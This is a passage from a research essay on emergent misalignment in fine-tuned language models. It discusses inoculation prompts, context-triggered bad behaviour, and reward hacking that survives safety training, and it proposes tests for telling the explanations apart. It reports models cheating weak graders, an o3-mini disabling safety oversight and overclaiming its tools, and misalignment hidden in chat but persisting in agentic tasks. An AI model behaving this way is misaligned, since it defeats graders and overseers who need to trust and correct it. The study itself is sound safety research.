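We would expect this if training makes the smallest change that fits its data. The chat examples limit the model's general tendency to misbehave, so the smallest change that fits the insecure code is to link bad behavior to code. In the mixture with 20% insecure code, the coding prompt multiplied GPT-4o's odds of misalignment by more than 70, compared with 4 to 10 in the corrected model.

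The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip. The misalignment was less confined in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

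Inoculation prompting adds a system prompt to the bad training data that explains the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to learn to behave badly in general. For insecure code, the prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting GPT-4.1 models behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to be truth-seeking. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code gave misaligned answers under those harmless prompts.

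The cue can also depend more on wording than on meaning. In one set of models, researchers used the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate against a planted Hitler persona. Restoring this prompt made the models identify as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, but the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at substantial rates. A differently worded inoculation prompt produced a much narrower cue, so it is hard to predict how broad a cue will be.

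The effect was weaker when a model was trained on its own answers or on answers that included written reasoning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers with an inoculation prompt. When the prompt was restored, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers that included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in the original version of the experiment. Both differences matter for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and often reasons before giving them.

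### A model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning

The planted behaviors above came from imitating bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case closer to ordinary training. Their models learned to exploit scoring flaws during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly.

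According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary of the results, safety training on chat-style prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-style tests. In agentic tests, as much as 70% of the earlier misalignment remained, which was the worst result among several tests. At that rate, a model that had misbehaved in 10% of agentic tasks before the safety training would still misbehave in 7% afterward.

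On the same scale, the insecure-code GPT-4o kept perhaps 2% of its misalignment in the coding context, if the 25.0% from the mixture with 90% insecure code is a rough guide to where it started. The reward-hacking result is therefore much stronger evidence that misalignment can survive in particular contexts. It also concerns misbehavior that earned reward in training, which is closer to what developers worry about than a few thousand examples of insecure code. Agentic tasks also differ more from ordinary chat than chat questions with a coding template do, which may partly explain why so much more misalignment remained in the reward-hacking case.

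Wang and colleagues found a related problem in a reward-hacking model that had received no correction. Other researchers had trained this version of OpenAI's o3-mini on programming tasks with a weak grader until it cheated around 80% of the time. It scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' main misalignment test. But compared with a version trained with a stricter grader, which hardly cheated, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often disabled safety oversight that got in the way of its task. So a score of zero on chat questions after safety training is weak evidence that the training removed the misalignment, unless the same questions had revealed it beforehand.

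Inoculation worked better in this setting than in most of the supervised experiments. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the tests did not include the inoculation prompt itself, which was the strongest cue in several of their own experiments.

### How to tell the explanations apart

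Misalignment could persist in agentic tasks because the safety data contain none, and the correction does not carry over to them. Alternatively, the model may have learned to misbehave only in tasks like those where misbehavior was rewarded. Or a general disposition to misbehave may survive in every context, with strong assistant behavior hiding it better in chat than elsewhere.

Existing results can't distinguish incomplete coverage from a learned condition very well. The agentic tasks were outside the chat-style safety data, but they also resembled the work in which the model had learned to cheat. The coding prompt has the same problem because it was absent from the corrective chat data but resembled the insecure code. GPT-4o's misalignment nearly disappeared under that prompt, which is evidence against incomplete coverage as the full explanation in that model, because the correction clearly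 reached a context that the corrective data didn't include.

The steering experiments show that a misaligned disposition can remain while hidden, since raising a single assistant feature was enough to make misaligned models behave well. Another result from Wang and colleagues is consistent with dispositions that persist in narrow areas. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions, mostly in a few areas such as reckless advice. Fine-tuning it on harmless data written by people raised this rate up to threefold, but only in the areas where it already misbehaved.

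A better test would include a context that appears in neither the bad data nor the corrective data. Researchers could fine-tune a model on insecure code, correct it with chat data, and then ask it the same questions in ordinary chat, in a code template and in a legal form. Before correcting the model, they would check that it also misbehaves in the legal form. A control model would be trained on the same chat data but not on the insecure code.

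Researchers could also lower the assistant features during ordinary chat. In the original GPT-4o, lowering many of these features caused little misalignment, so a large effect in the corrected model would suggest that the features had been suppressing misalignment that remained after corrective training.

| Explanation | Code template | Legal form | Chat with assistant features lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
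| Incomplete coverage | Misaligned | Misaligned | Like the control |
| Learned condition | Misaligned | Like the control | Like the control |
| General disposition under a cover | Misaligned if the cover is weak there | Misaligned if the cover is weak there | More misaligned than the control |

More than one explanation could be true of the same model, and then the sizes of the effects would matter more than the pattern. The control is important because even harmless fine-tuning can change these rates. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 training steps on harmless human-written data.

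The test would also need far more answers than usual. At the rates Dubiński and colleagues found after correction, 800 answers would contain about three misaligned ones with the coding prompt and probably none without it. With 10,000 answers in each context, we would expect about 41 and 4, enough to tell whether the misalignment rate with the legal form is closer to the rate with the coding prompt or the rate in ordinary chat.
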